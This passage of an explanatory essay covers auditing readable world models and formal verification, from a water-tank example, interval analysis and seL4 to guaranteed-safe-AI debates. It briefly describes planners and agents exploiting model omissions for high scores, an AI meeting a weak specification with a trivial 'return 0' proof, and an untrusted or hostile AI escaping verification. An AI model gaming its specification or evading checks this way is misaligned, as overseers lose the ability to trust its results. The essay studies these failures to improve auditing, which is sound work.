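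Suppose a model of a water tank has a variable called `valve_open`. A learned component sets the variable from the tank's electronic records, so no readable line of code defines it. The rest of the model is ordinary rules, such as one that lowers the water level while `valve_open` is true.

An easy way to start is to follow McDermott's advice and rename the variable to `G0034`. The auditor then asks someone who hasn't seen the original name to work out what the variable stands for. That person would probably notice that the level falls when `G0034` is true and conclude that it represents an open valve. This shows that the original name fits the way the rules use the variable, but not where its value comes from.

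Next, the auditor compares the variable with the real valve over 200 closings, and they match every time. But the variable might be tracking the controller's last command, the valve's position or the flow of water, which all change together in normal operation. If the valve sticks open once in 1,000 closings, there is only an 18% chance that 200 closings include a case where the command and the position differ.

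The auditor does better to look for situations in which the possible meanings come apart, and to create them if necessary.

| Situation | Last command | Valve | Water flowing | `valve_open` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opening | open | open | yes | true |
| Normal closing | close | closed | no | false |
| Valve wedged open, then told to close | close | open | yes | false |
| Valve opened on an empty tank | open | open | no | true |

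The third situation rules out the position and the flow, since the variable is false while the valve is open and water is flowing. The fourth confirms that the variable doesn't follow the flow. Only the last command matches in every row, so a better name would be `last_command_open`. These four chosen situations distinguish the three candidates, which the 200 ordinary ones could not do, but the variable might still follow something else that matched the command in all four.

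The auditor can also intervene on the model by setting `valve_open` to true and leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted level then falls as fast as the real tank empties through an open valve. The rules therefore treat the variable as the valve's position, but the learned component sets it from the last command. Whenever the valve sticks open after a command to close, the model therefore predicts a steady level while the tank drains.

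Researchers use similar interventions on models that generate images. They change one internal variable and observe how the picture changes. If changing a variable called `tree` alters only a patch of bark, the name is too broad. In large models of either kind, a concept may be spread over many variables, so changing one of them may have little effect even when the label fits the group as a whole.

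In 1979, a control panel light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The operators mistook this sign of the command for a sign that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and part of the core melted because the reactor lost cooling water through the valve for more than two hours before anyone shut off the flow.

Readable text would have made the tank auditor's work much easier if it had covered the variable's definition as well as its use. Suppose the model had contained this line instead of the learned component:

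```
valve_open = (last_command == "open")
```

The auditor would have seen the mismatch without going near the tank. The name `last_command` could also be wrong, but the controller's log of the commands it sent is far easier to check than the position of a valve inside a pipe.

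## Proofs, restricted languages and other guarantees

A reader could tell what `valve_open` stood for from one line of readable code. Most properties depend on many lines and on every possible run of the program, which is more than a person can follow or test. But the text determines all of those runs, so a computer can analyze them together from the text.

### Analyzing every run of a loop at once

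The function below repairs the fault in `drain` by never removing more water than the tank holds.

```
def drain_all(volume, rate):
    while volume > 0:
        step = min(rate, volume)
        volume = volume - step
    return volume
```

Suppose the starting volume is a whole number from 0 to 10, the rate is a whole number from 1 to 4, and an auditor wants to know whether the volume ever becomes negative. The auditor could run all 44 combinations, but the following method works equally well for ranges in the billions.

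Interval analysis tracks only the lowest and highest values each variable might have at each point in the program. It is a form of abstract interpretation, a general theory of such approximations that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977.

| Point in the program | `volume` | `step` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 to 10 | not yet set |
| Just inside the loop | 1 to 10 | not yet set |
| After `step` gets its value | 1 to 10 | 1 to 4 |
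| After the subtraction | −3 to 9 | 1 to 4 |

The −3 comes from subtracting the largest step from the smallest volume, and the 9 from subtracting the smallest step from the largest volume. The program then returns to the `while` line, which it can reach either from the start or from an earlier pass, so the analysis merges the two ranges into −3 to 10. The test lets only values from 1 to 10 into the loop, so a second round adds nothing and the analysis can stop. Its results hold for any number of passes. Since the loop ends only when the volume is 0 or less, the function must return a value from −3 to 0.

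The analysis doesn't settle so quickly for some loops. If the program also counted its passes through the loop, the counter's upper limit would rise by one in every round of analysis. After a few rounds, an analyzer replaces the limit with infinity, which is correct but not very informative.

The analysis is sound because every value the function can return lies within the computed range. It proves that `drain_all` never returns −4 or 5. It returns "unknown" for whether the result can be negative, although the result never is. The −3 in the range combines a volume of 1 with a step of 4. `min` rules out that combination, but interval analysis records the two ranges separately and not the relation between them. The original `drain` gets the same final range and can return negative values, so "unknown" doesn't tell the auditor whether the program has a fault. Rice's theorem allows for such an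 analysis because the analysis may leave cases undecided. A more detailed analysis could also record that `step` never exceeds `volume`, which would settle this case but take more computation.

### Proving an invariant

A person can settle it with a short proof that uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. Here the invariant is that `volume` is at least 0 whenever the program reaches the `while` line, and the proof is by induction on the number of passes through the loop.

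1. Before the first pass, the volume is at least 0 because the tank starts with zero or more units.
2. Suppose the volume is at least 0 at the `while` line and the program enters the loop. `step` is then the smaller of the rate and the volume, so it is no larger than the volume, and subtracting it leaves at least 0.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, the volume is not above 0, and by the invariant it is not below 0, so the function returns exactly 0. The loop must end because every pass removes at least one unit. This proves that the function meets its specification for all whole numbers, not only those up to 10.

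The proof is correct, but the restriction to whole numbers matters because the proof assumes ordinary arithmetic, which Python doesn't always follow. For example, `drain_all(1e17, 1.0)` never stops, because Python's format for fractions doesn't keep enough digits for subtracting a rate of 1 to change a volume of 10¹⁷.

Invariants also help with rules that interact. In the earlier tank model, the first rule opens the drain when the level is above 8, the second starts the pump when the drain is open, and the third closes the drain when the pump is on. Suppose a reviewer writes down that, after the first rule has run, the drain should be open if the level is above 8. The second rule preserves this condition because it changes only the pump. The third rule breaks it whenever the level is above 8 and the pump is on. With 100 rules, the reviewer would make 100 such checks instead of examining 10³⁰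 combinations.

The drawback is that each check covers every state in which the invariant holds, including states that never occur. If someone deleted the second rule and the pump was always off, the third rule would be harmless but would still fail the check. The reviewer would have to add "the pump is off" to the invariant and prove that too. In a large program, most of the work can go into finding a set of invariants that support one another.

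### Languages that forbid some programs

Designers can make such proofs easier, or unnecessary, by restricting what programmers can write.

| Restriction | What it forbids | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total languages, such as Agda | Functions that call themselves, unless the language can confirm that the calls must come to an end | Every program stops |
| Bounded loops | Loops whose maximum number of passes is not fixed before they start | Every program stops, within a number of steps that a reader can bound in advance |
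| eBPF, for small programs inside the Linux kernel | Loops that a checker can't follow to the end, and memory access it can't confirm to be safe | A program doesn't hang the kernel or touch memory it shouldn't |

Each restriction also excludes some harmless programs. A total language would reject the function `steps` because nobody can prove that it stops for every positive whole number, although it may well do so.

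A guarantee that a program stops is also weaker than it may sound. With bounded loops, the body of `drain_all` could become:

```
for i in range(volume):
    volume = volume - min(rate, volume)
```

This version makes exactly as many passes as there are units of water at the start. If the rate is 0, it stops, unlike the original, but returns a full tank. A program that is guaranteed to stop can still run for a very long time. Two nested loops of a billion passes each would take about 30 years at a billion passes per second.

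eBPF shows how a restricted language works in daily use. It lets people add small programs to a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Before the kernel accepts a program, a component called the verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the range of each value, much as interval analysis does. It rejects any memory access that might fall outside the permitted area. Until 2019 the verifier accepted no loops at all. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every pass to the end without processing more than a million instructions in total.

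An auditor has to rely on the verifier's code, which can contain mistakes even if the method behind it is sound. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul found that the verifier computed wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations. An attacker could write a program that passed the verifier's checks but read and wrote anywhere in the kernel's memory, and Paul used the fault to take control of a Linux machine at a hacking contest. A similar fault in the handling of other 32-bit operations became public in 2021.

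### A verified kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

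The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first, an abstract specification, describes the effect of each request that a program can make. The second describes in more detail how the kernel produces that effect, and was translated automatically from a prototype written in a restricted part of the language Haskell. The team proved that every function in the prototype terminates. The third description is the C code. The proof shows that every step the C code can take has a matching step in the abstract specification, so many properties proved about the short specification also hold for the long program. The proof assistant Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

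| Work | Effort for one person |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 months |
| Haskell prototype | 2 years |
| C code | 2 months |
| Proof | about 20 years, including 9 on general tools and methods |

The seL4 proof runs to 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. In the first stage of the proof, between the two specifications, Klein and colleagues spent around 80% of the effort proving over 150 invariants. They expected the proof for another, similar kernel to take about 6 years. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, note that people still disagree considerably about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

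Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 that students' use of the kernel and work on a version for another processor had already revealed. The earlier stage had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix bugs. Many of these bugs were missing checks on what a user supplies, the kind of omission that caused Heartbleed. The finished proof covers every possible request, including malicious ones, and shows that none can crash the kernel or send it into an endless loop.

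The 2009 proof of seL4 depended on the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code being correct, and it left out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Later proofs for some versions also cover the machine instructions, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. In the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. The project is reporting on its own work, but both kinds of code belong to one kernel and come from one community, so the contrast is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference.

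The seL4 proof that secrets don't leak between programs covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the model leaves some channels out.

### Faults at the edges of verified code

Independent researchers have tested other verified programs and found a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, because if the results differ, at least one compiler must be wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

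One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. CompCert gave the wrong answer for this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in parentheses is 0 or 1, and −1 is below both, so the function should return 1, but it returned 0. This bug and five like it were in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Another problem arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. The main developer later extended the proof to more of the unverified part. Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. They had found bugs in the stage that improves a program's speed in all the other compilers, but found none in that stage of CompCert.

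In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer wrote that after the team added a larger integer type, Csmith found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. Stopping this way is inconvenient but much safer than silently producing wrong code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers.

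| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The program erased its old backup before the new one was safely stored |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the program that checks the proofs had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the system to ignore a repeated request |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

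One of the 11 occurred in code generated from a verified function. The code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory limits, just as the proof for `drain_all` did not cover rounding.

Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems for more than eight months, looking specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Users and developers had reported 12 such faults within a year in four widely used systems without proofs, but the researchers warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. They attribute the absence of protocol faults to redundancy. A verified part can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the verification, happens to hide it.

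### When the specification leaves something out

Redundancy doesn't help if the specification omits something people want. IronFleet, one of Fonseca's three systems, carried out a request only once even if the network delivered it twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests had been bank transfers, customers could have paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover repeated requests and hadn't considered them part of the property they proved.

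The specification for `drain`, which requires it to stop and return 0, has a larger hole. This function meets the specification perfectly:

```
def drain(volume, rate):
    return 0
```

The program is easy to prove correct but useless as a model of a tank. A better specification would require the program to list how much water leaves at each step, with no amount exceeding the drain rate and all the amounts adding up to the starting volume.

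Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for holes in a specification by deliberately damaging the program and running the verification again. If the program still passes with an important feature removed, the specification doesn't require that feature. An auditor who has the program text and the proof tools can do this with little effort, and it would have exposed the hole in IronFleet's specification.

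Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say they have proved that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. People therefore have less to read, and whole classes of errors can't occur in the specification. The seL4 project still tests verified code to check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

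Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behavior has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the worst case, as do the results on Bayesian networks. The tank specification has a hole for the simpler reason that its author didn't think of everything that mattered.

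### Proofs about programs nobody can read

A proof doesn't require the program to be readable. In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls a thought experiment in which P equals NP, so every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly. One could then find the smallest possible circuit for a hard task, such as planning a salesman's route through many cities, but would have "no clue why that circuit works".

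Ryan Williams replied that in such a world one could also find the shortest proof that the circuit works correctly. The proof might be as incomprehensible as the circuit, but a proof assistant such as Coq could check it. Any other provable statement about the circuit could be proved and checked in the same way. Someone could then know that the circuit always finds the shortest route without understanding any part of it. By contrast, someone who reads the rules of chess can understand them without seeing their consequences.

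Such knowledge is limited to the statement proved. A proof that the route is always the shortest doesn't show how long the circuit takes or how much power it uses, and someone has to think to ask about those.

Fortnow doesn't believe P equals NP, and suggests powerful AI models could explain their own decisions instead. A reader asked how anyone would know that ChatGPT's explanation was real, and Fortnow admitted some circularity. A formal proof avoids this problem because a small, simple program can check it even if no one trusts the proof's author.

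In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers from examples. An automatic method analyzed the network and wrote Python code for the procedure it had learned. The verification language Dafny then confirmed that this code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training examples. The proof covers only the code, so anyone who kept using the network would also need a proof that its outputs always match the code's.

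### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending such assurance to AI systems that act in the world. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates its safety specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Both kinds of guarantee depend on the world model, which should, where feasible, include futures that cannot happen as well as those that can, just as interval analysis included an impossible volume of −3.

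For example, suppose a tank holds 10 units and contains 4, and in the model between 1 and 2 units flow in each minute. A controller that shuts the inlet after three minutes provably prevents an overflow, even if the exact flow is unknown. But if a damaged valve lets in 3 units a minute, the real tank overflows, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson's first of five objections is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while engineers have only approximate models of the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that its landing software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a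 Mars mission fails.

Dickson writes that advocates mostly expect proofs that guarantee a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is more modest, because it also accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure. But that limit doesn't include the chance that the world model is wrong, so the objection still has force. Dickson adds that even a good model needs accurate data about the current state of the world, and that we are far from being able to collect such data for a human body or brain.

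The sharpest disagreement is over how much a model has to cover. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has around 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the actual proposal was narrower, for instance a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. The commenter is right that this doesn't require simulating a body, since the machine could compare each order with a list. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

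The same difficulty exists in pure software. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one programmer considered it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the programmer didn't see how anyone could even state the requirement that a program never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. Proving this would require a description of every system the program might affect.

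Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on one of the proposals Dickson criticized, replied that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. His aim is mainly to protect computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof that the design meets certain requirements, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. When another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

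Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Reproducible builds help for software, but Dickson expects that a physical machine would need intensive and continuous inspections.

### Proofs written by AI, and models that agents learn

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help people prove theorems, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with world models and specifications. AI has since improved quickly at writing proofs. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with proofs checked by computer in the language Lean. AI has also helped prove rules about very small programs, such as the six-state machines.

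If AI systems become equally good at proofs about software, they could take over the most time-consuming part of a project like seL4, where the specification took four months and the proof many years. An auditor wouldn't have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject an invalid proof. But the auditor would still have to read the specification closely, because an AI that only has to satisfy the specification for `drain` could deliver `return 0` with a valid proof.

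World models are at an earlier stage. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on Dalrymple's approach since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes that agents should learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version for a verifier to analyze. It doesn't report a finished system, but it cites earlier research in which the error introduced by the simplification could be measured.

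A guarantee can account for the model's measured error. Suppose a verifier proves that in the symbolic model, the chance of an overflow within 100 steps is at most 0.1%. If the model's probabilities for each step are never off by more than 0.01 percentage points in total, the error over 100 steps adds at most 1 percentage point, so the real chance is at most 1.1%. Over 10,000 steps the errors could add up to 100 points, which would make the guarantee useless. The error limit must also hold in every situation the agent might reach, including those it never met while learning. If the agent has only seen working valves, its measured error may be tiny, but that doesn't show what happens when a valve sticks.

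## What an auditor learns from a readable world model

A guarantee about an agent's actions depends on whether its world model is right in the situations that matter. If the model consists of readable rules, an auditor can check part of this by reading them. Checking other parts requires running the model, proving something about it, or measuring the world.

### Auditing a model of a water tank

The model below predicts how a water tank changes over one minute. Two units of water flow in, and an agent commands the outlet valve to open or close. A sensor reports the water level, rounded down to a whole unit. When the sensor reads 9 or more, an overflow rule opens the valve regardless of the agent's command.

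```
CAPACITY = 10
INFLOW = 2

def step(level, command):
    sensor = int(level)
    if sensor >= 9:
        valve = "open"
    else:
        valve = command
    if valve == "open":
        outflow = min(3, level + INFLOW)
    else:
        outflow = 0
    level = level + INFLOW - outflow
    spilled = max(0, level - CAPACITY)
    level = min(level, CAPACITY)
    return level, spilled
```

An auditor can list what the model contains by reading it. The model takes a level and a command, and returns a new level and the amount spilled. Nothing else carries over from one minute to the next. The model has no rain, no leaks and no second pipe. The auditor still needs tests, like those for `valve_open`, to check whether `sensor` matches the real instrument.

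An auditor needs some outside knowledge to compare a rule with the physics. In the model, an open valve lets out 3 units a minute as long as there is enough water. In a real tank that drains through a hole near the bottom, water flows faster when the tank is fuller, roughly in proportion to the square root of the depth (Torricelli's law). If 3 units a minute is right for a full tank, the flow at a level of 2.5 is only 1.5. The model predicts that an open valve will empty a full tank in ten minutes, but by Torricelli's law the level would stop falling at about 4.4, where outflow equals inflow. An auditor who knows the law can find this discrepancy by reading, but only a measurement can show how fast water flows through this valve, or whether a pump keeps the flow constant, as the rule says.

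A single prediction is easy to work out by hand. With a level of 8 and the command "closed", the sensor reads 8, the valve stays closed, the level rises to 10 and nothing spills. Running the model gives the same answer without the risk of a hand-calculation mistake. That risk grows with the length of the forecast, because each minute takes about ten small operations and an hour takes about 600.

It is harder to find out whether the model can ever predict a spill. An auditor could run it for every whole-number level from 0 to 10 with both commands. None of these 22 runs predicts a spill, but they leave out fractional levels such as 8.5. The program text shows that an open valve never raises the level, so a spill requires a closed one. The valve can be closed only if the sensor reads 8 or less, which means the level is below 9. Since a closed valve adds 2 units, water spills whenever the level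 is between 8 and 9 and the command is "closed". A run at 8.5 with that command confirms this, spilling half a unit.

Suppose the designers respond with a new version. A program that compares the two texts reports one altered line:

```
-    if sensor >= 9:
+    if sensor >= 8:
```

The auditor now knows what changed in the text, but still has to work out the consequences. In the new version, the valve can be closed only when the level is below 8, so the level can't go above 10 in the next minute. This proves that the new model never predicts a spill from any level between 0 and 10. Running both versions on the 22 whole-number cases shows that they differ only at a level of 8, where the command "closed" no longer keeps the valve closed.

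Omissions are the hardest to find by reading. An auditor can check the code to confirm that the model ignores a particular factor, but someone has to think of that factor first. Suppose the real valve closes at once but takes a minute to open after it receives the command, and nothing in the code suggests a delay. The engineers who installed the valve may know about the delay. If they don't, the auditor needs records from the tank.

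| Question | What reading provides | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What variables does the model contain? | A complete list | Tests on the real tank to check what the names stand for |
| Does the outflow rule match the physics? | The form of the rule, to compare with known laws | Measurements of the flow |
| What does it predict for one state? | An answer by hand, with some risk of error | One run, which settles it |
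| Can it ever predict a spill? | The conditions for a spill, if the model is small | A run that confirms a spill, or a proof that none can occur |
| What changed since the last version? | The altered line | Runs of both versions, and a new proof |
| What is missing? | Confirmation that a suspected factor is absent | Knowledge of real tanks to suspect it, and data to show whether it matters |

### A planner that exploits an omission

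Suppose an agent uses the new version to keep as much water as possible in the tank for fighting fires, without spilling any. Its planner runs all 1,024 possible sequences of commands for the next ten minutes through the model and picks one with the highest average water level among those that spill nothing. If the tank starts with 7 units, an optimal plan is to command "closed" every minute and let the overflow rule open the valve. The table shows what happens in the model and in the real tank, whose valve opens a minute late.

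| Minute | Level in the model | Level in the real tank | Spilled in the real tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The real tank spills a unit every five minutes, or 12 units an hour, although the proof about the model is still correct. A cautious human operator who opened the valve whenever the level reached 5 would never have let the tank exceed 9 units, even with the delay. Years of such operation would include no spills, though a minute-by-minute comparison with the model would reveal the delay. The planner causes spills because it searches for the highest level the model allows, where the missing minute matters most.

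*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping ways in which agents earn a high score by unintended means. Sometimes the goal is flawed, and designers have to change what they reward. In other cases the goal is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch or omission in its training environment, which designers have to fix. The tank agent's goal already forbids spilling, so its designers have to fix the model.

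*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J_model(π) be the total reward that the model predicts on average for policy π, and J_world(π) the reward it would really earn. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_world(π′) > J_world(π)

In the tank, π could be "always command closed" and π′ "command open whenever the level is 6 or more". The model predicts an average level of about 8 for π and 6 for π′, with no spills, so π ranks higher. In the real tank, π spills and π′ doesn't. The paper proves that if an agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, such a misranked pair exists unless the model ranks policies exactly as the world does. The proof excludes trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. It doesn't show that a planner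 will choose the overrated policy or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a milder version of the problem can't occur.

Omitting a rule can weaken an agent's play even if its world model passes every accuracy test. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of games as Python code, which a planner then searched. The usual check is whether the model predicts every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. In one small board game, a tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without that rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered. An agent with an equivalent hand-built model then played 4,800 games against an opponent with the correct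 rules. It scored 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 for an equally matched agent.

Aguilar Martín summarizes the danger of an omitted rule in a formula:

danger = cost in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the check. If r is 2.5%, a check of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time and a check of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. If one random game in 1,000 triggers the rule, a check of 100 games misses it 90% of the time. The formula assumes that the check catches any error that comes up and that the games are independent.

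More examples of play did not repair the models. The language models correctly wrote down rules they were told, but in these experiments they never inferred the missing rule from examples. Small games with fully stated rules showed no such gap. Checking the models in situations that a planner would seek out helped more. In a game that Aguilar Martín built to expose the problem, a faulty model passed a check of 2,000 random games and lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. An auditor of the tank model should likewise test it at the levels the planner prefers.

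Planners exploit neural world models in the same way. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner had to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. One learned model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it, and improving the search could not correct this error. The researchers collected the agent's failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder version of the task rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers found the fault by examining failed attempts, because a neural model has no grasping rule to read.

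### Why the model alone does not predict the agent

The tank agent's behavior depends on its goal as well as its model. Suppose another agent has the same model and planner but has to deliver as much water as possible to a field. It will command "open" every minute and run the tank dry. An auditor who reads only the model could not predict whether an agent would empty the tank or keep it nearly full.

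The agent's behavior also depends on how far ahead its planner searches, even if the goal is fixed and the model is accurate. Suppose the designers add the valve's delay to the model, and the tank holds 7 units with the valve closed. Whatever the agent commands, the valve stays closed for the next minute and the level rises to 9. A planner that searches one minute ahead therefore finds no difference between "open" and "closed", and may pick "closed". The valve then can't open in time during the following minute, and a unit spills. A planner that searches two minutes ahead predicts the spill and commands "open" at once.

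To predict what an agent will do, an auditor needs its goal, its search method and its model, and usually has to run them together. With the model alone, the auditor can predict what the agent will expect to happen if it takes a particular action, such as closing the valve at a level of 7. These predictions help explain a bad decision afterwards and can show in advance where the agent's expectations are wrong.

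### A learned model with 4,000 lines

The tank model has 16 lines. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a much larger one for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. The system learned from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames, in which the player never scored, and produced more than 4,000 lines of Python. That is over ten times the length of the longest program that Basili and Selby's reviewers had to check.

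The code consists of many small programs called experts, each covering one regularity. In one expert, a player who presses nothing while touching a conveyor belt moves left at speed 1. The system assigns most of the probability to that speed and a little to the alternatives. If an expert doesn't apply, or makes no prediction about some quantity, it assigns all values the same probability. The system then combines the experts using the same formula as Khan and colleagues' survival-game model, which raises each expert's probabilities to the power of its weight. It deletes experts whose weight falls below 0.01.

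A simplified calculation shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the only possible speeds are "left" and "still", and the conveyor expert gives "left" a probability of 0.9. A second expert, invented for this example, encodes the rule that a player who presses nothing stands still, and gives "left" a probability of 0.1. If the conveyor expert has a weight of 2 and the second expert a weight of 1, the products are 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for "left" and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for "still". Dividing each product by their sum gives the predicted probabilities, 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "still".

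| Weight of the conveyor expert | Weight of the standing expert | Predicted probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The text of both experts is the same in all three rows, so an auditor also needs the weights.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the large model with a shorter one from WorldCoder, which writes a single program and produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game. That program predicted that the player could fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. A reader might have noticed these mistakes quickly, but the program was of little use for planning. Of the methods compared, only the agent with the larger model reached the key. It still lost at Pong, the other game in the experiments, by about 12 points on average.

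Even the larger model predicted the next frame entirely correctly for only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also added constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it. With the constraints, the planner succeeded in 5 of 9 tries instead of 2, while prediction accuracy rose only from 30% to 31%. Nine tries are too few to be sure of the improvement, but the result fits Aguilar Martín's finding that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model supports planning.

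The system can also deal with exploited errors. Its planner uses the model to map which places the player can travel between. When a route fails in the real game, the system updates the model and removes that connection from the map. This is a sensible way to learn a video game, where failure does little harm. An auditor of a system that controls real equipment would want to find most false routes before the agent tries them.

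### How well people use transparent models

The audit of the tank assumed a reader who makes no mistakes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well ordinary people can work out a model's output when given all of its rules or numbers. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. The worksheets for the last two broke the arithmetic into steps.

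For each model, participants first calculated a yes-or-no output for a given input. They then predicted the output for a slightly different input, without a new worksheet. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either task.

| Model | First output correct | Output after a small change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
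| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest, yet more than a third of participants got at least one of the two questions about them wrong. Participants' predictions about the neural network after a small change were no better than chance. Some participants needed over 30 minutes to calculate one of its outputs.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each calculation took. In their example, the same decision tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, because the second follows a longer path. Across the models, participants took longer when there were more operations. Their accuracy also fell, but this trend was clear only for the decision trees. The results suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks in the experiment needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model.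 The data were also artificial, with inputs called `a` and `b`, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject to catch a mistake.

Calculating a model's output is different from noticing that the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied both in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, and the others saw a black box. All received the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their answers came from how the experimenters presented the model.

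In the first experiment, people who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates. For an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the inside of a model corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. These results held in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

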